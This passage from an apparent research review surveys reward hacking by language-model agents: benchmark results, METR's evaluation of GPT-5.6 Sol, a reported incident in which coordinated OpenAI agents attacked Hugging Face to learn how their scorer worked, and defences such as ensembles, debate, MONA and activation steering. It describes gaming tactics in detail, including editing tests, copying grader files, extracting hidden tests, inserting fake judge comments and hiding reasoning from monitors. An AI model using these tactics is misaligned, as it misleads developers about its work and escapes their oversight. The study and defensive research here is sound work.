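Models with similar rates also used different methods. On the contradictory tests, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of exploits by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including counting how often a test had called a function and changing the answer accordingly. Making the tests read-only therefore worked particularly well against Opus 4.1 but left other exploits open. Hiding the tests reduced exploitation to almost zero but lowered scores on the original tasks.

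### Lower frequency with greater ability

The same pair of models can produce both results, as an invented example shows. Suppose an older and a newer model each try to exploit the tests in half of the cases where they can't find an honest solution. The older model's attempts succeed 40% of the time and the newer model's 90%. If $a$ is the share of tasks that a model solves honestly, $w$ the share of its failures in which it tries an exploit, and $e$ the share of those attempts that succeed, the frequency of exploitation is

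$$(1-a)\,w\,e.$$

| Tasks | Older model solves honestly | Newer model solves honestly | Older model exploits | Newer model exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 90% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Hard | 5% | 30% | 19% | 31.5% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 20% | 45% |

On ordinary tasks, the newer model is more than twice as good at exploiting the tests as the older one, but it does so less than half as often because it has fewer failures to cover up. On hard tasks, it exploits the tests more often than the older model, and on impossible tasks, more than twice as often.

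A change in willingness can reverse the order again. If the newer model's developer trains it to try an exploit in only 5% of its failures, its rate on impossible tasks drops from 45% to 4.5%, below the older model's, even though its attempts succeed as often as before. A change like this could explain why some developers' models are exceptions to the trend.

### Equal success and unequal exploitation

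*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that willingness to exploit varies separately from general ability. Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching server logs, training a small model and speeding up a program. Every task had both an honest solution and available shortcuts. Thaman scored correctness and exploitation separately, so a run could count as both. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it, which took two steps. The model took the shortcut without first failing at honest work, a case the formula above doesn't cover.

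The table shows five of the models. The harder versions of the tasks require more honest work.

| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks, which a general difference in ability can't easily explain.

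Training is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same architecture and pre-training data, but trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.3 percentage points higher (95% interval 8.9 to 17.4), and the difference was similar in all four task families. Thaman cautions that the two models' later training differed in other ways. Even if reinforcement learning is the cause, it could work in several ways. It may have turned exploits that the model happened to find by searching into habits, or made the model more inclined to do whatever a grader rewards, as the growing grader gap in o3 suggests.

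Thaman's smallest figures deserve little weight. Thaman reports exploit rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in individual families, but ten instances of a six-step task give only 60 steps to score, so a single exploit would be a rate of 1.7%. The reported rates may be weighted averages. Even so, the large differences between groups of models are more trustworthy than the order within a group.

Zhong and colleagues changed willingness more directly by giving the same model different instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 exploited the tests in 92% of cases under a loose prompt. The rate fell to 1% under a strict prompt, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test and not to shape its code to pass. For o3, the strict prompt reduced the rate from more than 85% to 33%. Scores on the original problems didn't change significantly, so the prompts had not made the models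 worse at programming. The loosest prompt told the models to pass all the tests, so some exploits under it may have been attempts to follow instructions.

Exploit rates also fell when Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help on the software tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A ranking of models by exploit rate may therefore depend on which instructions the experimenter chose.

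### Difficulty relative to the model

All 13 models in Thaman's benchmark exploited the harder tasks more than the standard ones. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 alone could be due to chance, but the pattern across models almost certainly isn't. Thaman aimed to make the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones.

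Zhong and colleagues found more exploitation on easier tasks. This seems to contradict Thaman's result, but difficulty has different effects in the two benchmarks. In Thaman's, harder tasks take more honest work, while the shortcut stays the same length. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, the tasks are impossible to solve honestly, so extra difficulty mostly makes the exploit harder to complete.

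A benchmark with fixed tasks also becomes easier for each new generation of models. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models 154 hard contest problems in a folder that also contained the tests, so a model could copy the expected answers or edit the files. They found no significant trend in exploitation over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. The models that exploited less also tended to solve more problems, so they can't rule out that exploitation is moving to harder tasks rather than disappearing.

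Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. GPT-5, working through OpenAI's Codex agent, copied expected answers into its program on four of these nine, compared with 0.7% of the other 145 problems. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three of the nine and 2.1% of the others. Both models exploited the tests far more often when a correct answer could fail, though nine problems are too few to give a precise rate.

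Gabor and colleagues report that those rates are also much higher than the roughly 0% and 5% that Zhong and colleagues found for the same two models on impossible contest problems. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to copy an expected answer that is correct, even if arbitrary, than one that is plainly wrong. If so, willingness depends on the exploit as well as the model.

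### Changing the environment instead of the model

Thaman also ran the models in a *hardened* environment, with stricter checks at each step, protected files, less access to other files and randomised intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single measure, protecting the evaluation files and checking outputs more strictly, cut exploitation by 41.5%. Reducing file access cut it by 36.9%.

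The models had the same knowledge and skill in both environments, so most of the exploits must have depended on openings that the experimenter could close. This supports the view that the evaluator's errors matter at least as much as the model's abilities. Thaman expects closing such openings to help less as models find subtler exploits.

Zhao and colleagues had less success when they showed agents more tests, including tests that combined features. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has no signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too difficult for the agent.

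### What counts and what gets caught

The definition of reward hacking can by itself change which model looks worse. Claude Sonnet 4 copied answers on 2.1% of the 145 sound problems and gave *heuristic solutions* on another 20.7%, for example by solving small cases properly and returning a fixed guess for large ones. GPT-5 gave heuristic solutions on 0.7%. Gabor and colleagues don't count these as reward hacking. If they did, the rates would be 22.8% for Claude and 1.4% for GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues' measure would include any heuristic solution that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones.

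*Hack-Verifiable Environments* argues that comparisons across models remain limited partly because exploits cannot be reliably detected automatically. Zhong and colleagues could test detection directly because every pass on their impossible tasks was an exploit. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. Some of the missed exploits came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping a program compatible with older versions. A model that learned to justify its exploits better would therefore appear to have stopped exploiting if it were judged by a detector like this.

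### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran into several of these problems in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Sol exploited the tasks so often that the result depended mostly on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of detected exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
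|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The first treats every exploited task as one that Sol couldn't have solved honestly, and the last treats every exploit as real work. Discarding the exploits left METR without data on several of the longest tasks.

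METR detected exploits at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code meant to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both exploits took programming skill and some interest in how METR would score the work. But METR judged, from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. If that is right, general ability probably doesn't explain the higher rate. Training and willingness are more likely causes, and METR says prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect the rate. METR's tests focused on capability rather than alignment, so they don't show which of these mattered most.

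METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and says it might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a complicating finding from Apollo Research, another safety group with early access. Apollo found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have recognised tests less often or just mentioned them less. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

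METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account, and it mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

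The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to obtain the flag. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

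Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make the flags appear legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, also reports that this was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack.

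The agents did not find the general method they were looking for during the investigation period. Their attempt was extremely sophisticated by the measures used for other exploits, but there is no evidence that the attack itself caused the scorer to accept a wrong answer.

### Search, skill and interest in the scorer

Parallel search helped because the agents could share what they found, so one agent's discovery became exploit knowledge for the rest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack needs two separate discoveries, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making both, and the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is only about 0.12%. If the agents pool their discoveries, each discovery has about a 70% chance of being made by somebody, so the group has both about 49% of the time. The actual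 attack did develop in this way, with one agent finding an initial weakness, another confirming it, and hundreds of others taking it up within hours.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the other agents. Selecting each agent separately by its own score would not directly favour such sacrifices. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

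Security skill made the discoveries possible. If each agent's chance of making a given discovery had been one in a million instead of one in a thousand, 1,200 agents would have had only about a 0.24% chance of making at least one of the two. Skill raises each agent's chance and the number of agents multiplies it, so we can't divide the outcome into a share due to skill and a share due to the number of agents.

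The agents' interest in the scorer seems to have determined what they used their skill for. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This is evaluator modelling, but their model of the scorer was wrong, which made their behaviour worse. A simpler agent that submitted the flag and waited for the result might have passed without attacking anyone.

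Other influences are just as hard to separate. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent, while Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. As in ImpossibleBench, agents could not succeed honestly on the impossible tasks. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack soon after it began, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

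The investigators could not query the main model, so they couldn't repeat its runs under different conditions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, all from agents that had used the message board, and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could redact non-public information.

To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to run the same agents in a secure copy of the environment and change one condition at a time. Stopping the agents from communicating would test the effect of shared search, and replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones would test the effect of having no honest solution. The experimenter could also tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checked only the flag. That would probably remove their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, but it would let them pass every impossible task by submitting a flag they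 had already worked out.

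## Which defences work against which ability

A long, dull essay that exploits a grader looks the same whether the agent found the exploit through search, was told about it, or guessed correctly what the grader rewards, so a developer can easily choose a defence against the wrong cause. The exploit then usually keeps working, and some defences also make it harder to detect.

### Limiting search

Fewer samples, a stronger KL penalty and earlier stopping all limit search directly. They help when good outputs are easier to find than exploits, as in Wahi's five-output example, where average quality peaked at eight draws. Developers rarely have a gold reward, so the peak is hard to locate.

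*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether a detector can locate the onset of exploitation from the policy's outputs and visible scores, without information about the judge's biases. Over six training runs, a purpose-built detector gave the closest estimates. General-purpose coding agents often detected exploitation but placed its start too early or too late, so they are a poor guide to when to stop training.

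*SimHack* learns from a few smaller runs and simulates others to choose a safer run in advance. In one application, it found orderings of the same tasks that allowed training to continue 96.6% longer without exploitation. It also found that the starting rate of exploits doesn't by itself determine when exploitation begins, since the timing varied substantially even between repeated runs.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than stopping early, but penalties seem to help more in some other settings. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored answers to grade-school maths problems. The judge could see the correct answer, yet the policy quickly learned to fool it with superfluous brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented most of this. Gradient regularisation,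 which steers training away from regions where the objective changes steeply, also prevented most of it and gave better final accuracy. For some proxies, however, gradient regularisation could itself cause exploitation, according to the paper.

### Five graders instead of one

A developer can also make the evaluator harder to search. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score (*worst-case optimisation*), and the average minus a multiple of the variance (*uncertainty-weighted optimisation*). Here is how the rules would treat two invented essays:

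| Essay | Scores from five graders | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Padded | 8, 8, 7, 8, 5 | 7.2 | 5 | 6.5 |

The padded essay wins under the average. The honest essay wins under the two conservative rules, because one grader penalizes the padding. If that grader also gave the padded essay an 8, the padded essay would win under all three rules.

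Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design with open models, including a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of up to 1.3 billion and a gold model of 7 billion. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times stronger and noticeably lowered gold reward. The ensembles still helped when the proxies were about as large as the policy, so the defence does not require an evaluator much larger than the policy.

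Later theory shows how far this can go. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging reward models reduces exploitation. But averaging only removes errors that differ between models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ judges whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

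$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, best-of-n sampling overrates the selected output by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from a constant offset for the prompt. With 10,000 draws and $\sigma = 1$, the bound is 4.3 points for one judge and 1.9 for five judges with uncorrelated errors. If the correlation is 0.5, five judges lower the bound only to 3.3, and adding more judges cannot lower it below 3.0.

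Disagreement between the judges can't reveal the part of the error they share. Suppose all five graders give an essay two points too many. Their scores would be the same if the essay were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality. The members of an ensemble like the one Coste and colleagues built may share errors because they all learned from the same data. If the teachers who marked the original essays favoured length, five graders fitted to their marks would probably all favour it too.

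*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the worst-case idea from a few trained models to every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward. But caution during one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase exploitation once the policy starts to learn online.

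If knowledge is the cause, limiting search achieves little, because the policy can exploit the grader on its first attempt. A KL penalty can even preserve the exploit, because it pulls the policy back towards a starting point that already contains it.

### Retraining on what the policy now writes

A reward model usually learns from outputs that the policy produced before optimisation, and then has to score outputs that look increasingly different. The common remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with a policy of 410 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

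The most reliable version trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four. Beyond about 200 nats, gold reward had fallen below zero in the first round but stayed above zero in the fourth.

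Part of the improvement came from more data, since the last reward model was trained on four rounds of comparisons. But reward models trained only on the latest round also did much better than the first model, with no more data. So the new comparisons must have helped partly because they covered the policy's newer outputs.

Retraining the evaluator was much less effective when each round continued training the policy from the previous round. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Correcting the evaluator therefore does not necessarily fix a policy that has already learned to exploit it.

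*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update the reward model without new human judgements, which are expensive. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with its text, and a small part of the reward model is retrained at every step. With one training algorithm, this raised the policy's win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, the retraining data are the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, with the highest marked as better. If a padded essay already gets the top score, the update would teach the reward model to prefer it more strongly. The method may help a reward model keep up with a changing policy, but it has no obvious way to correct a reward model that confidently scores bad answers highly.

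When the evaluator follows a written checklist, or *rubric*, developers can also repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the rubric that the policy optimises keeps changing. This should make it harder for search to exploit a single faulty criterion, but it can't help with a fault that affects every criterion, such as a judge that is too lenient.

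All of these methods work only if somebody can recognise the error. Wolf and colleagues' gold model was right by definition, but a human rater who also overrates long essays would pass the same mistake to every new reward model. And if a policy exploits the evaluator by modelling it, it can try to model and exploit each retrained evaluator too. Similarly, new attackers kept finding ways past the defences of KataGo's developers.

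### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic can point out errors that a judge would miss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, tested this on competition-style maths problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model provides the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it tried them itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

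In the baseline, a player called Alice writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, writes a short critique before the judge votes, and receives one minus Alice's reward. The same policy learns both roles. Neither version uses the correct answers to compute the reward.

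The baseline policy soon began to exploit the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct. Alice inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

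Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer than in the baseline, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only modestly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

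The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training could therefore explain some of the delay in exploitation, but probably not all of it, since accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held.

These results also bear on the capability gap. Alice overtook the same judge in both versions, which differed in the help the judge received. Her lead as a problem-solver was larger under debate, yet only the baseline collapsed.

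Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then exploited the judge faster, and a single critique protected it less than before. Letting Alice reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. But Bob sometimes argued dishonestly, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem.

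Debate introduces a second player, Bob, who can exploit the judge. In early runs without word limits, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Bob also learned slowly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, even though he could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

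Debate in which the critic may only dispute whether an answer is correct won't help if the agent exploits a leaked answer rather than a weak judge, because the copied answer is correct.

### Closing loopholes

Removing a leak works well when the problem is that the policy knows about it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of training on mixed agent tasks, describes coding agents that recovered reference solutions from version histories, copies of the source code and software caches. In one environment during an early run, agents did this in 12.3% of all attempts but 42.8% of those that earned a positive reward. Exploitation was therefore much more common in the attempts the policy was rewarded for than the overall rate suggests. The researchers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files.

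Developers can also look for leaks before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes a *hack agent* whose only job was to find exploits in the training environments. It found many that the developers had not seen in training or covered in their clean-up. They repeated the process until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

That is a sensible standard, but its reliability depends on how hard the hack agent searched. If the agent fails in 1,000 independent attempts at one environment, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 0.3%, but a long training run can still find much rarer exploits. A policy that learns new skills during training may also become better at finding exploits than the hack agent was.

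Hiding the scorer removes another kind of knowledge. Exploitation almost disappeared when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, and it fell sharply in Thaman's hardened environment. But a hidden scorer still returns a score, and reinforcement learning can use that score to find an exploit. Wong's policy learned to replace the function that tested its programs without ever seeing the function's code.

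Patching known loopholes can also lead search to new ones. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose strategies under simulated regulations, such as rules on share trading or bankruptcy. After each round, they added a patch to the rules for every successful loophole. The policy received no reward for a strategy that violated a patch and extra reward for one that beat the best score so far. They report that the policy moved on to subtler loopholes and that the process did not stabilise.

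Thirty-two of the environments used real regulations with historical patches removed, to test whether the policy would rediscover the loopholes. Reinforcement learning found loopholes corresponding to 61% of the missing patches. Best-of-n sampling with the same budget found loopholes for 54%, without seeing any new patches. Search from the original policy was therefore enough to find most of them, although the model may also have read about the real cases. In a separate check, the policy couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, so it seems to have found new loopholes without an accurate model of its evaluator.

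If a policy is willing to look for loopholes but a developer treats the problem as knowledge of one loophole, the patch works and the policy finds the next one. Beigi and colleagues saw this when they closed two of three loopholes. Inoculation prompting instead leaves the loophole open. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models told about a loophole during training used it nearly 100% of the time, and almost never once the researchers removed that instruction.

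### Removing the reward for long plans

Some exploits need an early step that pays off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for that early step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow from it. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") gives it credit only for

$$r^I + r^A,$$

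where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later.

In one MONA experiment, a model writes tests for a programming task and then writes a program, which earns reward by passing those tests. Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being valid, and the program then passes all the simple tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours simple tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA gives both kinds the same credit for the first step, so it does not push the model towards simple ones. In the actual experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests and earned more observed reward, while the MONA agent wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

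In another experiment, a model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

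The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on what happens after a step. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision of a fixed second model, the agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. The overseer has to judge each step by whether it looks sensible in advance, so the agent can't learn an excellent strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems.

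MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. The agent in the programming experiment could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and an agent writing essays could still pad them. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the approver, so if the approver is a model that makes errors, search can exploit those errors one step at a time.

### Monitoring a policy that models its evaluator

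A policy that works out what its evaluator will accept may do some of this in its written reasoning, where a monitor can find it. The monitor loses much of its value once training penalises what it finds. Suppose a policy produces 100 exploits, 90 with a written plan and 10 without. If training penalises the written plans, the other 10 still earn full reward, so exploits without a written plan become more common. The monitor then reports fewer exploits, whether or not exploitation has fallen. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn of this danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

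A monitor that affects the reward is part of the evaluator, so search can find its errors like any others, even if the policy does not understand the monitor.

Hidden reasoning is not always a response to the monitor. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent hid nationality from a monitor that penalised any mention of it. But in one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions, and the agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

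Developers can instead leave the monitor out of training and act on what it finds while the policy is in use. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B on the impossible programming tasks from ImpossibleBench. From a small set of transcripts, they found a direction in the model's activations that separates passages where it commits to an exploit from passages where it declines one. They then capped the activations along that direction. With $p$ for the position of an activation $h$ along a direction $v$ of length one, and $\tau$ for the threshold,

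$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\,p-\tau)\,v.$$

If the threshold is 2, an activation at 5 moves back to 2, and one at 1 stays at 1. Most of the model's reasoning therefore continues unchanged.

Without intervention, the model exploited 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced exploitation to 3% or less without significantly changing the share solved. The most effective method, adding an optimised constant vector to every activation, reduced exploitation to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original tasks. After the researchers adjusted the strength of the interventions on some of the examples, the interventions also reduced exploitation on tasks outside programming.

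Adding a page of principles against reward hacking to the prompt worked nearly as well, with a rate of 2%. The principles evidently changed the model's inclination to hack rather than its abilities. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less reliable over very long tasks. They tested only one model, mainly on one set of programming tasks.

The direction may represent a decision to cheat rather than a prediction about the evaluator. If so, it would miss exploits that the policy represents as honest work, such as the early ones that Beigi and colleagues observed. Search and habit can both produce such exploits. Steering also leaves the policy's knowledge in place, and Beigi and colleagues found that a policy could relapse quickly after a period of good behaviour. If developers kept training the policy with the intervention on, search could select for exploits that don't use the capped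 direction.

A policy that acts on beliefs about its grader might also behave better if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, as the late o3 checkpoint did. Models don't often seem to question such beliefs. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 26,000 outputs from models trained to reward hack and found only one in which a model considered that the implanted information might be false. Still, this approach relies on the policy not discovering what the grader really rewards, and continued training would give it many chances to do so. It would be safer to make the belief true by correcting the evaluator.

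| Cause | Defence | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Conservative ensemble with a small KL penalty | Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation | Errors that all the graders share; exploits that are already common |
| Evaluator's errors | Retraining on current outputs | Wolf and colleagues narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward | Raters with the same bias; policies that are already overoptimised |
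| Evaluator's errors | Debate | Kenton and colleagues kept accuracy near its peak | A critic that exploits the judge; leaked answers |
| Knowledge of a loophole | Closing leaks and hiding the scorer | Thaman cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% | A policy that looks for the next loophole |
| Multi-step planning | MONA | Farquhar and colleagues prevented exploits that ordinary training produced | Single-step exploits; approval based on outcomes |
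| Evaluator modelling | Changing activations during use | Meek and colleagues cut exploitation from 27% to between 0% and 3% | Exploits that the policy takes for honest work |

### Modelled people and held-out people

Everitt and colleagues' remedies replace a user whom the agent can influence with an estimate of what an uninfluenced person would say. Whether the agent can exploit that estimate depends on two things that are easy to confuse. One is whether the optimiser *queries* the evaluator, meaning that it uses the evaluator's scores on the agent's outputs to help decide which outputs to keep. The other is whether the agent knows how people judge.

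They combine into four cases. The reasoning here is analysis, not an experimental result, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about human judgement produces an essay that would fool a typical reader 1% of the time, and an agent that understands readers well and uses that understanding does so 30% of the time. Suppose also that a model of a typical reader makes the same mistakes as the reader, and that an essay which fools it gets the top score. The table gives the chance that the selected essay is an exploit:

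| | Agent doesn't know how people judge | Agent knows how people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser queries the modelled reader about 100 essays | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Nobody is queried, and a held-out reader sees one essay | 1% | 30% |

In the top left cell, the agent understands nothing about people, but it gets the missing information one score at a time from a model of the reader built from people's judgements. The agent can't influence those people, but the model still scores every query. Querying the model is also cheaper than asking a person and isn't limited by fatigue, so the agent can search far more.

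Knowledge matters less when the agent can make queries. Here, it raises the chance of an exploit from 63% to almost 100%, but an agent without it would also reach almost 100% with 1,000 queries. Knowledge would matter more if exploits were much rarer.

A held-out reader is someone whose judgement does not influence the optimisation. For example, the developer might train the agent by imitation and ask for the reader's verdict only at the end. The ignorant agent fools this reader only by luck. The knowledgeable agent still does so 30% of the time, because it may have learned from ordinary text that people like confidence, flattery and length. Holding the reader out removes the feedback but not what the agent already knows about readers. To counter that knowledge, the developer would need a defence against evaluator modelling, or a reader who judges differently from most people.

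Held-out evaluators can also miss exploits that search found against a different evaluator. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a policy's answers before and after training against rubrics, using two outside judges who did not see the rubric. On medical consultations, the training score improved, but one judge preferred the untrained policy's answers in about two pairs out of three, and the other preferred them in nearly all pairs. The two judges disagreed on science, and both preferred the trained policy on dialogue and writing. Their agreement on dialogue and writing may reflect real improvement, or a bias they share with the training judge. Another judge, from the same model family as the training judge, found less damage on the medical questions, which suggests that a held-out evaluator should resemble the one queried during training as little as possible.

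*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three leading models from different companies as judges. It keeps them out of training and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree. The agent therefore gets no feedback from these judges during training, but they can still make the errors that models have in common.

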